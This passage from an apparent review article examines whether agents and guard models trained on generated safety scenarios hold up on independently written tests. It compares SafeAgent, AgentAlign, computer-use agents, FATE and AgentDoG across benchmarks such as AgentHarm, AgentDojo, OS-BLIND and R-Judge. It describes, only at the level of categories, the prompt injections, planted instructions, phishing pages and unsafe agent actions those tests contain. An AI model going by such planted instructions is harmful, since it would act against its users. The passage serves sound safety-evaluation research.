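McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 sentence pairs from the same templates to the training data, none of them in HANS. Most of the models now did very well on HANS, but it had become a same-generator test for them, so the high scores might have shown only that they had learned the templates. To check, the researchers withheld some templates from the added data. BERT handled several of the withheld types but scored 0% on one, in which a passive premise does entail the hypothesis. The added data still contained many passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses, so BERT had probably replaced its old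 shortcut with a new one, treating a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

The added data also helped BERT on comparison sentences that other researchers had written with a different vocabulary, greatly on short sentences and modestly on long ones. So training on a challenge set's templates can teach a model something that carries over to other sentences, but the challenge set can no longer measure how much.

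### Annotators the model has never seen

The premise-blind experiments treat a dataset's writers as a group. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) distinguishes between individual writers, which makes it the closest precedent for agent scenarios. A few workers often write most of a dataset, and each has habits, as a generator does. Geva and colleagues trained BERT on three datasets that record who wrote each example: MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

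Their first experiment added the writer's identification number to each example. If the answer were unrelated to who wrote the example, the number should not help. Accuracy rose by 1.6 to 4.2 points, although the rise on CommonsenseQA could well be due to chance (p = 0.12).

Next, they tested whether a model could identify the writer from the text alone by training BERT to recognize each dataset's five most productive writers. On CommonsenseQA, it recognized them with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. On OpenBookQA, it recognized the most productive writer, who wrote 24% of the examples, with a score of 0.8. On MultiNLI, the scores were below 0.5.

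In their main experiment, Geva and colleagues picked five groups of five less productive writers, held out everything one group had written, and trained on the rest. They compared the result with that from a random split of the same size, in which the same writers can appear in both the training and test sets.

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without and with writer's number | Change on unseen writers compared with a random split, in points, for each group |
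|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2, 56.4 | −23.3, −19.4, −14.7, −13.7, −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6, 55.3 | −9.5, −6.1, +1.6, +1.8, +6.5 |
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9, 84.5 | −4.6, −1.5, −1.1, +0.5, +2.5 |

On OpenBookQA, the random split overstated accuracy for all five groups, by almost 17 points on average. The figures for individual groups are rough, because each held-out group had written only about 44 to 131 questions and results varied a lot between runs. Accuracy did not drop consistently on the other two datasets. OpenBookQA's writers invented the wrong answers as well as the questions, so their habits may have left more clues to the right answer.

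An unseen writer may also just write harder questions. When Geva and colleagues held out the most productive writers one at a time, accuracy rose for some and fell for others, as one would expect if difficulty varied. They then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of the held-out writer's examples into the training set and removed the same number of other examples. If the questions were just hard, this should barely change accuracy. Accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points for every one of these writers on both question-answering datasets, but hardly changed on MultiNLI. The test does not separate habits of phrasing from habits of topic, but in either case the model had lacked familiarity with the writer rather than the ability to answer.

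An agent developer could use this method when an agent does badly on independent scenarios. The developer would move some of those scenarios into training, keep the training pool the same size, and retest the agent on the rest. A sharp rise in the score would suggest that the old pool had not prepared the agent for scenarios from that source. The remaining scenarios would no longer be an independent test of the retrained agent, so the developer would need another independent test for the final score.

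Geva and colleagues recommend that training and test sets have different annotators. MultiNLI shows the limit of this advice. Its 380 writers left few personal traces, and holding some of them out changed results little. Yet a classifier could guess more than half the labels without the premise, and models trained on the dataset learned the shortcuts that HANS exposed. All 380 writers had followed the same instructions, so splitting the data by writer left the habits those instructions encouraged in both the training and test sets. For generated scenarios, changing the language model is like changing the writer, and the prompts and risk taxonomy are like the instructions. A developer who changes only the model could miss patterns that the prompts put into every scenario.

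### Whether better training methods close the gap

Domain generalization aims to close any gap the test set exposes by changing how the model is trained. The model trains on data from several sources and must do well on a source it has never seen. Plain training pools all the examples and minimizes the average loss, while other methods also use the source labels. CORAL pushes a network's internal features to have the same averages and correlations in every source. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every source. Group DRO concentrates on the source where the loss is highest.

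*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared plain training with eight methods designed for unfamiliar data sources, all under identical conditions. Its testbed, DomainBed, has seven collections of images, each divided into sources such as photos, sketches and cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one source at a time, trained on the others, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Plain training averaged 67.0% on the hidden sources, and the best specialized method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. No method beat plain training by more than one point on average under any of the three rules they used to choose settings. Earlier papers had reported larger advantages, partly because they compared new methods with weaker versions of plain training.

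The rule for choosing settings mattered more in Colored MNIST, which uses colour as a deliberate shortcut. A handwritten digit's colour helps predict its label, but to a different degree in each source. When the researchers chose settings on held-out data from the training sources, IRM scored 51.8% and plain training 52.0%. When they chose on data from the hidden source, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. IRM could avoid the shortcut only when its settings were chosen on data from the hidden source, which it was supposed to do without. Models that use the shortcut score better on validation data from the training sources. The same would be true of agent versions that use a generator's shortcuts, if a developer compares them on a validation set from that generator.

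Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves question whether anyone needs a model to recognize cartoons after seeing only photographs, as DomainBed tests. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with changes of source that happen in practice. A tumour detector was 93.2% accurate on slides from the hospitals in its training data and 70.3% accurate on slides from a new hospital. A code-completion tool got 75.4% of class and method names right in repositories it was trained on and 67.9% in new ones.

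The team included only datasets with large drops, so they are not typical of all changes of source. The team also describes changes that made little difference to performance, such as from one product category to another in Amazon reviews.

Koh and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a new source from the effect of a harder test. Wheat heads are harder to count where the plants grow close together, so a model might do worse in a new country even if it had trained on images from there. They trained a second model on a mixture that included images from the test countries, then tested both models on the same images. The second model scored 63.3% and the original scored 49.6%, so most of the shortfall came from the original model's unfamiliarity with the new countries. Comparing safety gains also helps separate the two effects and needs no training data from the new source, but it relies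 on the untrained model's score as a measure of how hard each test is.

On nine of the ten datasets, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO beat plain training only once between them, by 1.8 points. The exception was the tenth, in which a model sorts online comments into toxic and harmless. Its test groups had appeared in training, though some were rare. Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56% to 70%, still far below the plain model's 92.2% average. Giving more weight to rare cases helps when the training scenarios include some, but it cannot add situations that the generator never produced.

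Later studies have mostly upheld the finding. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the success of plain training a "persistent puzzle" and cites a newer, better-tuned version of it that beat all recent methods on DomainBed. It also argues that models could gain by using information about the source when making predictions. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) gives the DomainBed result as its reason for running a similar comparison on models that combine several kinds of input.

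Small advantages also tend to disappear when experiments are rerun. In published results on wildlife camera pictures, CORAL scored 1.5 points above plain training. When *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both, CORAL scored 7.4 points below plain training.

The standard image benchmarks have become less useful as tests. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that their sources are not well separated. CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, does well on these benchmarks without further training, possibly because its training data included some of the pictures. Published safety benchmarks can leak into an agent's training data in the same way.

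### From labelled sentences to agents

The premise-blind test can be adapted for guard models. A developer can take scenarios with harmless requests and have a classifier predict, from only the request and the tool list, whether the trajectory will turn out unsafe. If the danger enters later, in a tool output or in the agent's own choice, the classifier should do little better than chance. A high score on held-out scenarios would mean that the generator writes requests or tool lists differently for safe and unsafe cases, a difference that testing the guard model on a random split would not reveal.

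The sizes of the drops do not carry over to agents, because these models all gave one answer to a fixed input, while an agent acts many times in one run. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1% of steps on familiar scenarios and 2% on unfamiliar ones. If steps were independent, 18% of 20-step runs would include at least one such mistake on familiar scenarios and 33% on unfamiliar ones, so a one-point difference per step would become a 15-point difference per run. But steps are not independent, since an agent that misses a warning at step three may see another at step eight and stop in time.

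Today's agents also start from much stronger models than BERT, which McCoy and colleagues tested in 2019. They found BERT less prone to some of the shortcuts than models trained on MultiNLI alone, and thought its extra pretraining might be the reason. Today's agents may have enough general knowledge to ignore cues that misled older models.

A single generator, on the other hand, may be narrower than any crowd. MultiNLI had one set of instructions, but 380 people interpreted them. A pool of scenarios that one language model writes from one set of prompts is closer to a dataset with a single annotator, so no split can put a new annotator in the test half. Varied prompts and invented personas might make one model write like several people. A developer can check this with the experiment that Geva and colleagues ran, by holding out a persona and seeing whether the score falls. Even if it doesn't,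 all the personas come from the same model, so only scenarios from outside the pipeline can show what they have in common.

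## How do safety-trained agents score on scenarios written by someone else?

Agents trained on generated scenarios usually do become safer on scenarios from other sources. How much of the gain carries over is less clear, because only one of the five training studies below published all four scores needed to measure optimism. Two published only scores on outside scenarios, and two tested their agents' actions only on held-out tasks from the training benchmarks.

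### One training method, three tests

Zhou and colleagues published all four. They called their method AutoSafe in a 2025 preprint and SafeAgent in the 2026 conference version. The main scores are the same in both. They trained four open models on scenarios built from 500 user instructions written by GPT-4o.

Zhou and colleagues ran each model with and without this training on three tests: SEDA, which has 50 new scenarios from the same method; 50 scenarios based on ToolEmu tasks; and 32 real terminal cases. They call Qwen-turbo the "base model" for the first two tests, so it is unclear whether that model wrote the scenarios, acted in them or both. For the third test, the annotators started from 50 terminal commands.

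The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the agent did nothing unsafe on a single attempt, before and after training.

| Model | SEDA | ToolEmu-derived | Real terminal cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 → 62.0 | 20.0 → 58.0 | 31.3 → 62.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.3 → 64.0 | 20.0 → 64.0 | 37.5 → 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.0 → 68.0 | 32.0 → 74.0 | 28.1 → 59.4 |
| GLM-4-9B | 26.5 → 76.0 | 36.0 → 78.0 | 46.9 → 71.9 |
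| Mean | 18.7 → 67.5 | 27.0 → 68.5 | 35.9 → 64.8 |
| Mean gain | 48.8 | 41.5 | 28.9 |

The team's own test overstates safety by 19.9 points compared with the real cases. The gap is 7.3 points compared with the ToolEmu-derived test, but that test is only partly independent.

The final scores are close, at about 68, 69 and 65. The trained agents acted unsafely in 32.5% of risky situations on SEDA and 35.2% on the real cases, so the SEDA result alone would have underestimated the real rate by 2.7 percentage points. The gain is smaller on real cases because the untrained models scored higher there.

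A higher starting score leaves less room for improvement, but that does not explain the whole difference. Training also removed a smaller share of the failures on the real cases (45%) than on SEDA (60%) or the ToolEmu-derived test (57%).

SEDA gave a close estimate of the trained agents' remaining failure rate, but it would mislead a developer who wanted to know how much the training had helped, for example to compare it with a cheaper method. The measured benefit was 49 points on SEDA and 29 on the real cases. The failure rate estimate was close only because the untrained models did better on the real cases and the training helped less there, and these two differences nearly cancelled. Nothing suggests that they would cancel on another test.

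### What 32 cases can show

Each real case is worth 3.1 points. A single model's score has a standard error of about 8 points on those cases and about 7 points on a 50-item test, so the differences between the final scores mean little.

The difference in gains is larger and has the same sign for all four models. But all four ran the same 32 cases, so they are not separate confirmations. If the runs were independent, one model's 20-point difference in gains would have a standard error of about 15 points. Averaging over four models lowers that to between 7 and 15 points, depending on how correlated their results are. Running the trained and untrained versions on the same cases probably lowers it further. The direction is fairly credible, but the true optimism could be a few points or well over 30.

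The danger appears late in even fewer scenarios. When it first appeared after more than three steps, the trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each scored 33.3%, Llama-3.1-70B scored 66.6% and GLM-4-9B scored 100%. These scores suggest a group of about three scenarios, too few to tell how the agents would handle long jobs.

### Why the untrained models started higher

One likely reason is that the pipeline keeps a scenario only after an agent has done something unsafe in it. Untrained models therefore score low on the resulting test almost by construction, which leaves a lot of room for training to raise their scores. The annotators looked for risky commands, without requiring that a model had already failed on them.

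Weak agents may also be harmless because they complete few tasks. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B completed 30% of the SEDA tasks and 40% of the ToolEmu-derived ones. This cannot be the full explanation, since Llama-3.1-70B completed 78% to 88% of the same tasks and still had the second-highest starting score on the real cases.

The subject matter also differs. All 32 real cases involve a terminal, while SEDA also covers social media, banking, shopping and medical records. The smaller gain might therefore be due mostly to the terminal setting rather than to who wrote the scenarios or whether they were real.

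Results for closed models are further evidence against calling the real cases easy. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro without extra training. They averaged 21.4% on SEDA, 32.8% on the ToolEmu-derived test and 22.7% on the real cases, so the real cases were about as hard for these models as SEDA. With a different base model, the correction for difficulty might have been much smaller.

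### Withheld risks, other generators and other graders

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether their training carries over to risks it did not cover. They trained a model on eight of the ten risk types and tested it on scenarios with the other two. They did this for five pairs of omitted types, such as data loss and ethics, or financial loss and illegal activities. On average, the models beat their untrained versions by 28 points and came within 2.3 to 3.6 points of models trained on all ten types. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned abstract safety concepts rather than just memorized patterns.

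The experiment shows that an agent doesn't need examples of each risk type. But the withheld scenarios came from the same pipeline, with the same instructions, tools and grader. The risk types also overlap. One worked example in the generator's prompt, about an agent that posts a file of tweets without reading it, lists privacy leakage, ethics and bias as possible outcomes. A team that withholds privacy and bias scenarios could still train its agent on scenarios about posting unread tweets, labeled as ethics.

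The safe response is also often the same. Zhou and colleagues give five examples of what the trained Llama-3.1-70B does at the dangerous moment. In three it ends the run, in one it asks the user a question, and in one it checks for files it might overwrite. A habit of pausing before an irreversible step would help with all ten risk types, and would be useful in a real agent. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent pauses because the step is irreversible or because the scenario looks like the ones it trained on.

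An agent that always stopped immediately would avoid unsafe actions but complete no tasks, so the team checked task completion by hand. Completion rose for every model on both simulated tests, including from 40% to 92% for Llama-3.1-8B on the ToolEmu-derived test. However, the pipeline writes an expected outcome for each scenario, and sometimes the agent is expected to ask the user, so pausing can count as success. The team doesn't report completion rates for the real cases.

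In the conference version, Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 or Qwen-72B when making the training data. Llama-3.1-8B scored 60% on SEDA with Claude 3.5's data and 76% with Qwen-72B's, compared with 62% with GPT-4o's. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% with either replacement, compared with 68% with GPT-4o's data. They infer that the benefit comes mainly from the structure of the pipeline and not from any one model. The scores fit that inference, but every version of the training data also shares that structure with SEDA. Repeating the comparison on the real cases would have been more informative. Llama's 76% might be due to similarities between Qwen-72B's data and SEDA, which was made with Qwen-turbo, a model from the same family. However, that score is only seven scenarios above the GPT-4o result, and Qwen2.5-7B shows no similar increase.

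Zhou and colleagues also tried other graders on two of the trained models. GPT-5-chat gave single-attempt scores 2 points below GPT-4o's. A program that searches for five kinds of dangerous command was more lenient, giving Llama-3.1-8B 79.3% where GPT-4o gave 58%, and Qwen2.5-7B 91.1% where GPT-4o gave 74%. Switching from GPT-4o to this program therefore raised scores by 17 to 21 points, far more than the choice of test changed the final averages. The paper describes the regraded scenarios as terminal tasks, but GPT-4o's scores are identical to those for the ToolEmu-derived test, so it is unclear which scenarios were regraded. It reports no scores from the other graders for untrained models, so the gains from training can't be compared across graders.

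### Refusing harmful requests

Most of Zhou and colleagues' scenarios involve well-meaning users, while *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to refuse harmful requests and carry out harmless ones. Its generator started from 8 categories of harm, divided into 64 subcategories. A language model proposed chains of one to five actions that could cause each harm, such as finding source material, making a fake video and uploading it. People reviewed the chains and kept 240. A model then picked specific tools for each chain and wrote both harmful and harmless requests for it, so that the agent could not judge a request by its tools alone. The final training set has 18,749 examples, including 4,010 from two existing public datasets.

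The main test was AgentHarm, a benchmark that Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2024. It has 176 harmful tasks in 11 categories and 176 harmless counterparts, all written by hand. No one on Zhang's team worked on it.

The risks in AgentHarm still overlap with those in the training taxonomy. Of the four AgentHarm categories that Zhang and colleagues discuss by name, cybercrime and disinformation have close counterparts in the taxonomy. Hate speech is near the taxonomy's bias category, and harassment is related to its subcategories for cyberstalking and doxing. AgentHarm therefore tests whether the training carries over to other people's scenarios about largely familiar harms.

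| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before → after | Harmless tasks refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.0% → 79.5% | 0.0% → 2.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 0.0% → 5.7% |
| Functionary-Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 0.6% → 12.5% |

The agents made these large gains without refusing everything, although Functionary-Small refused one in eight harmless tasks. On the malicious queries in ToolSword, a second outside test, Ministral-8B's refusal rate rose from 58.2% to 100%. The other two models already refused more than 90%, so they had little room to improve.

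Zhang and colleagues publish no score on unused requests from their own generator, so the in-distribution figure is missing. The outside result on AgentHarm still limits how large the optimism can be, because no safety gain can exceed 100 points. A model that gained 79.5 points on AgentHarm can have at most 20.5 points of optimism. Functionary-Small gained 35.8 points, so its optimism could be as high as 64.2 points, a limit too loose to be informative.

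Refusal may carry over unusually well because models have already learned it in chat. According to Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini refused roughly 90% or more of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a chat benchmark, but fewer than 20% of the tasks in AgentHarm. For models like these, training mostly has to extend refusal to requests that involve tools. Training an agent to notice a payroll file in a cleaning job has no similar behavior to build on.

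### Agents that operate a computer

Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to operate a desktop computer from screenshots, using a mouse and keyboard. In their pipeline, language models write ordinary office and web tasks, each with a program that checks the result. The pipeline then plants one of five hazards: a deceptive pop-up, on-screen text with unauthorized instructions, a phishing page, stray login details or a note with malicious commands. The team kept 460 recordings in which an agent noticed the hazard and still finished the job. They also curated by hand 81 recordings in which the agent refuses because the request is harmful or cannot be completed safely.

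Another team wrote the safety test, OS-BLIND. In its 300 tasks, the user's request sounds harmless, but carrying it out in that setting does harm. Kang and colleagues trained versions of the agent on different data mixtures for the same number of steps. They also measured ordinary competence on OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks.

| Training data | Harm avoided on OS-BLIND | Tasks completed on OSWorld |
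|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 6.7% | 49.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and generated hazards | 13.0% | 53.2% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 67.7% | 48.5% |
| All three | 66.3% | 49.7% |

The generated hazards added 6.3 points, and the 81 refusals added 61 points. A developer who had compared only the descriptions of the risks would have expected the opposite, because the hazards resemble OS-BLIND more closely in that both combine an innocent request with a danger in the environment.

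The hand-curated and generated examples also teach different behaviour, so the comparison does not show that hand-curated examples are better. OS-BLIND counts any run without harm as a success, even if the agent refuses or gets stuck. It gives no extra credit for avoiding the danger and finishing the job, which is what agents learn from the generated hazards. The recordings of those hazards did help on OSWorld, where the score fell to 43.2% when Kang and colleagues replaced them with more refusals. The OS-BLIND score barely changed, at 66.7%.

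Here too, the team reports no in-distribution score, meaning one on unused hazards from its own pipeline, but the recordings give some indication of how hard those hazards are. Qwen3.7-Plus made the recordings of ordinary tasks and apparently those of the hazards. If so, it safely completed about half of the 914 hazard tasks but avoided harm on only 5% of OS-BLIND. That is a wide gap between two sets of scenarios that are both presented as covering dangers in a computer's environment, though the prompts and the number of attempts may have differed. The gap is a difference in difficulty for one model, not an effect of training.

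### When an outside benchmark becomes training data

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) uses AgentHarm as a source of training data, whereas Zhang and colleagues used it as an independent test. In its method, FATE, an agent attempts tasks from one part of AgentHarm and one part of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Automatic checks identify the failed runs, and the agent writes eight corrected versions of each. The same checks then select the corrections that are safe, useful and valid, and the agent trains on those. The main experiments repeat the cycle twice.

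The team tested five models on held-out tasks from the same two benchmarks. On average, the success rate of injected attacks fell from 75.4% to 50.2%, and the share of attacked tasks that the agents completed rose from 16.8% to 42.8%. Compliance with AgentHarm's harmful requests fell from 66.9% to 15.2%.

People wrote these tasks without a scenario generator, but the same problem arises because the tasks not used for training share their authors, tools and harm categories with the training tasks. The checks that selected the training examples also score the test. Yin and colleagues did use one outside benchmark, ATBench, but it has the trained model judge records of other agents instead of acting itself. We therefore don't know how these agents would behave on someone else's scenarios.

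In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) similarly trained four open models on half of ToolEmu's 144 tasks and tested them on the other half, with three different random splits. Plaut graded more carefully, using GPT-5 mini to score the models trained on Qwen 3 32B's preferences and Qwen 3 32B to score those trained on GPT-5 mini's. A model therefore could not do well just by learning one grader's quirks, though both graders used the same instructions and the same prepared list of risks for each task.

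Safety training made the models much safer on the unused tasks, and 84% of the gain survived a second round of training for helpfulness. This is good evidence that the gain persists on ToolEmu, but it may not persist as well on other scenarios, which Plaut did not test.

Plaut also found that on ToolEmu, an agent that gathers information and then offers the user clear options, without acting, usually gets a perfect safety score and a high helpfulness score. An agent that had learned to pause would therefore do well on both ToolEmu and SEDA, which may explain why SafeAgent's gains on the two tests were so close. Across all of Plaut's training runs, safer models tended to be less helpful (R² = 0.77), so a safety gain reported without a measure of usefulness may partly reflect an agent that does less.

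### Gains by source of test

The table averages over the models in each study and converts every score so that higher is safer. It leaves out Plaut, who used a scale from 0 to 3.

| Study | Test | Relation to the training scenarios | Before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | SEDA | Same method | 18.7 → 67.5 | 48.8 |
| | ToolEmu-derived | Same method, other people's tasks | 27.0 → 68.5 | 41.5 |
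| | Real terminal cases | Collected by annotators | 35.9 → 64.8 | 28.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Own unused requests | Same generator | Missing | Missing |
| | AgentHarm | Other authors, overlapping harms | 24.8 → 84.6 | 59.8 |
| | ToolSword | Other authors | 81.8 → 98.8 | 17.0 |
| Kang and colleagues | Own unused hazards | Same generator | Missing | Missing |
| | OS-BLIND | Other authors | 5.0 → 66.3 | 61.3 |
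| Yin and colleagues | AgentDojo, unused tasks | Same benchmark | 24.6 → 49.8 | 25.2 |
| | AgentHarm, unused tasks | Same benchmark | 33.1 → 84.8 | 51.7 |
| | Outside test of actions | Other authors | Missing | Missing |

Comparisons between studies can easily mislead. Two teams reported gains on AgentHarm, and the gain was larger for the team that used it as an outside test than for the team that trained on part of it. The teams used different models and methods, and one counted refusals while the other counted compliance, so we can't use the difference in gains to judge whether shared scenarios inflate results.

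Most of the missing figures would take little work to produce. Zhang and colleagues could have set aside a few hundred of their generated requests before training, and Kang and colleagues could have done the same with their hazard tasks. Yin and colleagues could train on AgentDojo alone and test on AgentHarm, which would be demanding because resisting planted instructions and refusing a harmful user are different skills.

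## How do models that judge agent records score when the test generator changes?

Guard models are easier to compare across tests than agents are. An agent's score depends on the simulator, the number of attempts and the problems it happens to run into, but a guard reads a finished record, so every guard in a comparison can judge the same one. AgentDoG also reports scores for its base models before guard training, both on its own test and on tests by other people, so readers can work out how much its own test inflates the guards' results.

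### What a trajectory guard has to decide

A trajectory guard gives one verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", on a whole run. In *AgentDoG*, the correct verdict y for a run with steps t_1, …, t_n is defined by

y = unsafe if and only if Unsafe(t_i) is true for at least one step i.

One unsafe step makes a record unsafe, but a record is safe if the agent meets a planted instruction and ignores it. The guard has to judge whether the agent gave in to the danger, because a guard that only looks for signs of danger will flag safe records as unsafe.

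Accuracy counts false alarms and missed dangers equally, while F1 is more forgiving of false alarms.

### AgentDoG on its own test and on two others

ATBench is AgentDoG's test made with the same generator as its training data, but with unfamiliar tools. The first version, from January 2026, has 500 records. The AgentDoG team also used two outside tests, R-Judge (by Tongxin Yuan and colleagues) and ASSE-Safety (by Hanjun Luo and colleagues). The table gives accuracy before and after training for the three base models.

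| Base model | ATBench, January | R-Judge | ASSE-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.6 → 92.8 | 68.4 → 91.8 | 60.9 → 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.4 → 87.4 | 68.4 → 91.7 | 58.8 → 79.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6 → 87.6 | 53.7 → 78.2 | 55.2 → 81.1 |
| Mean gain | 32.4 | 23.7 | 22.1 |

All three guards gained most on their own pipeline's test. Qwen3-4B gained 31.2 points on that test, 23.4 on R-Judge and 19.5 on ASSE-Safety, so its own pipeline's test overstated the gain by 7.8 points relative to R-Judge and 11.7 relative to ASSE-Safety. Across the three models, this difference ranges from 4.7 to 13.5 points. Sampling error on a single comparison with R-Judge is about 7 points either way, so the smallest of these differences could be due to chance, but all six are positive.

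Qwen3-4B improved less on R-Judge than on ATBench partly because it started with a higher score on R-Judge and had less room to improve. Training removed 74% of its errors on R-Judge, close to the 81% it removed on ATBench, but only half on ASSE-Safety. Still, the guard gained at least 20 points on both outside tests, so it must have learned more than its generator's habits.

### How real R-Judge's records are

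R-Judge is best treated as an independently authored test rather than a sample of ordinary use, although AgentDoG's developers and their colleagues later described it as a collection of real agent records. It has different authors from AgentDoG's training data, and they arranged its records to cover ten risk types in 27 scenarios. More than half of the records are unsafe. They average about five turns and 470 tokens, or roughly 350 words, which is very short for a job on a real computer. In the record that Zhang and Zhu rewrote, the whole danger is one visible action, in which an agent turns off a security camera to save energy.

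It is also becoming too easy to separate the best models. Gemini-3.1-Pro gets 97.3% of it right with no special training.

### The April version

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), published in April, is a new version of the benchmark from a team that includes several people who had worked on AgentDoG. It keeps the risk taxonomy and basic pipeline design but changes much of the rest.

The new version has 1,000 records. They still average about nine turns, but their average length rose from 1,520 to 3,950 tokens. Some records now contain a delayed trigger, where a harmless-looking early step sets up a danger several turns later. Li and colleagues also wrote safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario. The new tool pool draws partly on ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, the two public collections behind AgentDoG's training tools, so it may overlap more with the guard's training data than the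 January pool did.

AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B scored 64.0% on this version. Its untrained base scored 55.7%, so the gain from training was 8.3 points, compared with 31.2 in January. The same laboratory made this revision using the same taxonomy, yet it reduced the measured gain far more than switching to an outside group's test did.

Measured by F1, however, AgentDoG's gain over the base model rose from 35.1 points in January to 45.6 in April. The base model's F1 fell from 57.9 to 25.5, and AgentDoG's fell from 93.0 to 71.1. In April the base model flagged very few records, which lowers F1 sharply, while AgentDoG flagged many, which lowers it much less. Flagging all 1,000 records would have scored 66.4, only 4.7 points below AgentDoG. Anyone who reports only a guard's F1 can therefore miss a collapse of this kind.

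### Was the new test harder, or did the guard fit the old one?

Models that never trained on the pipeline also scored lower, so some of AgentDoG's drop is not due to its training. The published accuracy and recall figures are enough to calculate how many safe records each model wrongly flagged. Each pair in the table lists January first, then April.

| Model | Accuracy | Change | Unsafe records caught | Safe records wrongly flagged |
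|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 92.8, 64.0 | −28.8 | 96%, 89% | 10%, 61% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.6, 59.2 | −25.4 | 70%, 64% | 0.4%, 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0, 69.0 | −21.0 | 98%, 79% | 18%, 41% |
| ShieldAgent | 76.0, 62.5 | −13.5 | 58%, 81% | 6%, about 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.6, 76.4 | +0.8 | 52%, 71% | 1%, 18% |
| Qwen3-4B (AgentDoG's base) | 61.6, 55.7 | −5.9 | 53%, 15% | 30%, 4% |

How much further AgentDoG's score fell than another model's depends almost entirely on which model is used for comparison. AgentDoG scored 64.0%. It would have scored 71.8% if it had fallen as far as GPT-5.2 and 67.4% if it had fallen as far as Qwen3-235B, so its excess fall is 7.8 points against GPT-5.2 and 3.4 against Qwen3-235B. The 3.4 points are within sampling error. The excess is 15.3 points against ShieldAgent, a guard from another team, and 29.6 against Gemini-3-Flash, whose score did not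 fall.

The two models whose scores fell most alongside AgentDoG's each helped to make one of the tests. GPT-5.2 was one of four models whose votes helped to set the January labels. All four agreed on 273 of the 500 records, and GPT-5.2's judgments on those would nearly always match the labels, so its January score is probably too high, which would exaggerate its fall. Qwen3-235B generated the April records, which might be harder for it to judge if it tends to accept behavior like its own, or easier if it identifies patterns in its own behavior. ShieldAgent has no such tie to either test, but its January score was 17 points below AgentDoG's, so it had less room to fall.

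Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores to longer records, more tools, delayed triggers and a wider range of risks. For AgentDoG, delayed triggers cannot be the main reason. It correctly judged 98% of the records in a subset chosen for long contexts with delayed triggers, and 100% in a subset with long web pages in the tool outputs. It also still caught 89% of all unsafe records. Nearly all of the drop in its score came from safe records. It wrongly flagged 10% of these as unsafe in January and 61% in April.

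The endings of the January records may be part of the explanation. According to *AgentDoG*, the pipeline generated a short summary of the safety outcome after all the planned steps were done, and included it in the trajectory. The summary described the attempted attack and how the agent dealt with it if the record was safe, or explained how the attack succeeded if it was unsafe. Li and colleagues list no such summary among the components of the April engine. If the guards were given these summaries in January, they had a cue that nearly stated the label, and AgentDoG had trained on many thousands of records with the same cue.

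Models without that training could also use the cue by reading it. That would fit their low false alarm counts in January, when Qwen3-235B wrongly flagged one safe record in 250 and Gemini-3-Flash flagged two. It would also mean that part of the drop in these models' scores comes from the generator's patterns rather than from difficulty, so subtracting their full drop from AgentDoG's would remove too much. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to check by deleting the summaries from the January records and running the guards again.

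The labeling method also changed. In January, the four models voted on the labels and people settled the disputed cases. In April, five members of the team checked all 1,000 existing labels and changed five of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts. Checking a label is easier than judging a record blind, and some verdicts are open to dispute. In one record, a user tells the agent to remove a named person from a support group and unassign that person's tickets immediately. The agent does so, and the record is labeled "unsafe" because the agent acted without confirmation. A guard that calls this record safe may just be applying a different standard.

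The comparison shows that a score of 92.8% did not hold up even on the next version of the same laboratory's benchmark. It also shows that a large drop can happen without any training on the old generator, since Qwen3-235B lost nearly as much as AgentDoG. It does not show how much of AgentDoG's 28.8-point drop came from a harder test and how much from its fit to the old generator. A crossed experiment like the one Torralba and Efros ran on car pictures could separate the two. It would train two guards from the same base, one on records from each engine, and test both guards on both versions. Difficulty would then affect both guards equally, so any advantage that each had on its own engine's test would be due to fit.

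### The transfer experiment

Li and colleagues note that a guard trained on synthetic records might learn generation artifacts instead of safety. To test this, they used the April engine to make 2,000 new records, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on them and tested it on R-Judge, where accuracy rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. They conclude that the engine captures patterns that carry over to real agent records, not just artifacts.

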